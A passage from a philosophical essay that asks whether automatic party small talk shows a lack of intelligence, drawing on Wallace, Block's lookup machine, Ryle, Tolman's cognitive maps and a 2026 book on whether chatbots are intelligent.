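Another objection is that anyone can claim to have a capacity that never shows. Somebody who says that party guests could think if they wanted to should be willing to test it. An experimenter could interrupt guests at random moments during small talk and ask them something they have probably never been asked before. The guests would need a reason to care about the answer and a chance to ask for the question to be repeated. If most of them gave replies that fitted the question, they had the capacity all along. If they went on producing stock phrases even when they were listening and wanted to help, that would be much better evidence for Wallace than any number of recordings of small talk.

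A rough version of this experiment happens whenever somebody comes out of the kitchen and tells the guests that the oven is smoking. They generally do not reply with a stock greeting such as "Lovely to see you".

The capacity comes in degrees. One guest might recover as quickly as Helen, another might need a minute, and some questions would defeat them both. A person can also have a great deal of this capacity and seldom use it in conversation. Automatic talk may even leave more room for thinking. Helen could worry about her oven because her small talk needed so little attention.

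This answer to the argument requires less than the others, because one can accept that most talk is stored as long as one doesn't conclude that all of it is.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

How much of Helen's talk was ready-made is a hard question of fact, and so is whether she could have answered the man's question ten minutes earlier. Wallace and Block disagree about such facts, and better recordings or a few interruptions could change their minds.

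Whether psychologists need to know what happens inside a speaker is also partly a question of fact, and behaviourists disagreed about it. Skinner held that inner processes were not relevant to predicting and controlling behaviour. But the American behaviourist Edward Tolman, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, thought that a rat turns what it senses into a tentative map of its surroundings, and that this map determines what it does. If knowing about the map lets us predict where the rat will go, and knowing only its past rewards does not, then Tolman is right about the rat.

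Other disagreements would remain even if everybody knew all the facts. Two people could watch a film of the party, agree about how Helen came to say "Busy, you know how it is", and still disagree about whether the remark was intelligent. Ryle and Block could agree about everything the lookup machine does and how it does it, and no experiment would help them decide what to call it. Block imagined an objector who said that creatures quite unlike us might have their own word, "shmintelligence", for what goes on in them, and asked why our word should be any better. He replied that he excluded the machine because its processing was simple, not because it was different from us. But unless he can say how rich the processing has to be, the dispute about borderline cases is partly about where to draw a line.

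People want the word for a purpose, so such a choice of words isn't arbitrary. The man with the daughter needed to find somebody who could think about a question that was new to them. A list of stock phrases would not have helped him, and neither would a guest who had nothing else to offer. If everybody agreed to stop using "intelligent" because most party talk is automatic, he would still need to tell such a guest from one who could think about his question, and he would soon want another word for the difference.

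Talk is also only one place to look for intelligence. While Helen was saying "uh-huh", she was going back over her afternoon, trying to remember whether she had taken the bread out before or after the telephone rang. Pothos and Widdows (2026), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, ask whether chatbots are intelligent in the way we are or in some other way, and consider evidence from animals and the history of intelligence testing. They trace how Western societies came to value written intelligence so highly, and think this is why chatbots that use language as well as we do are such a challenge. People who put less weight on words might be less troubled to learn that small talk is mostly stock phrases.
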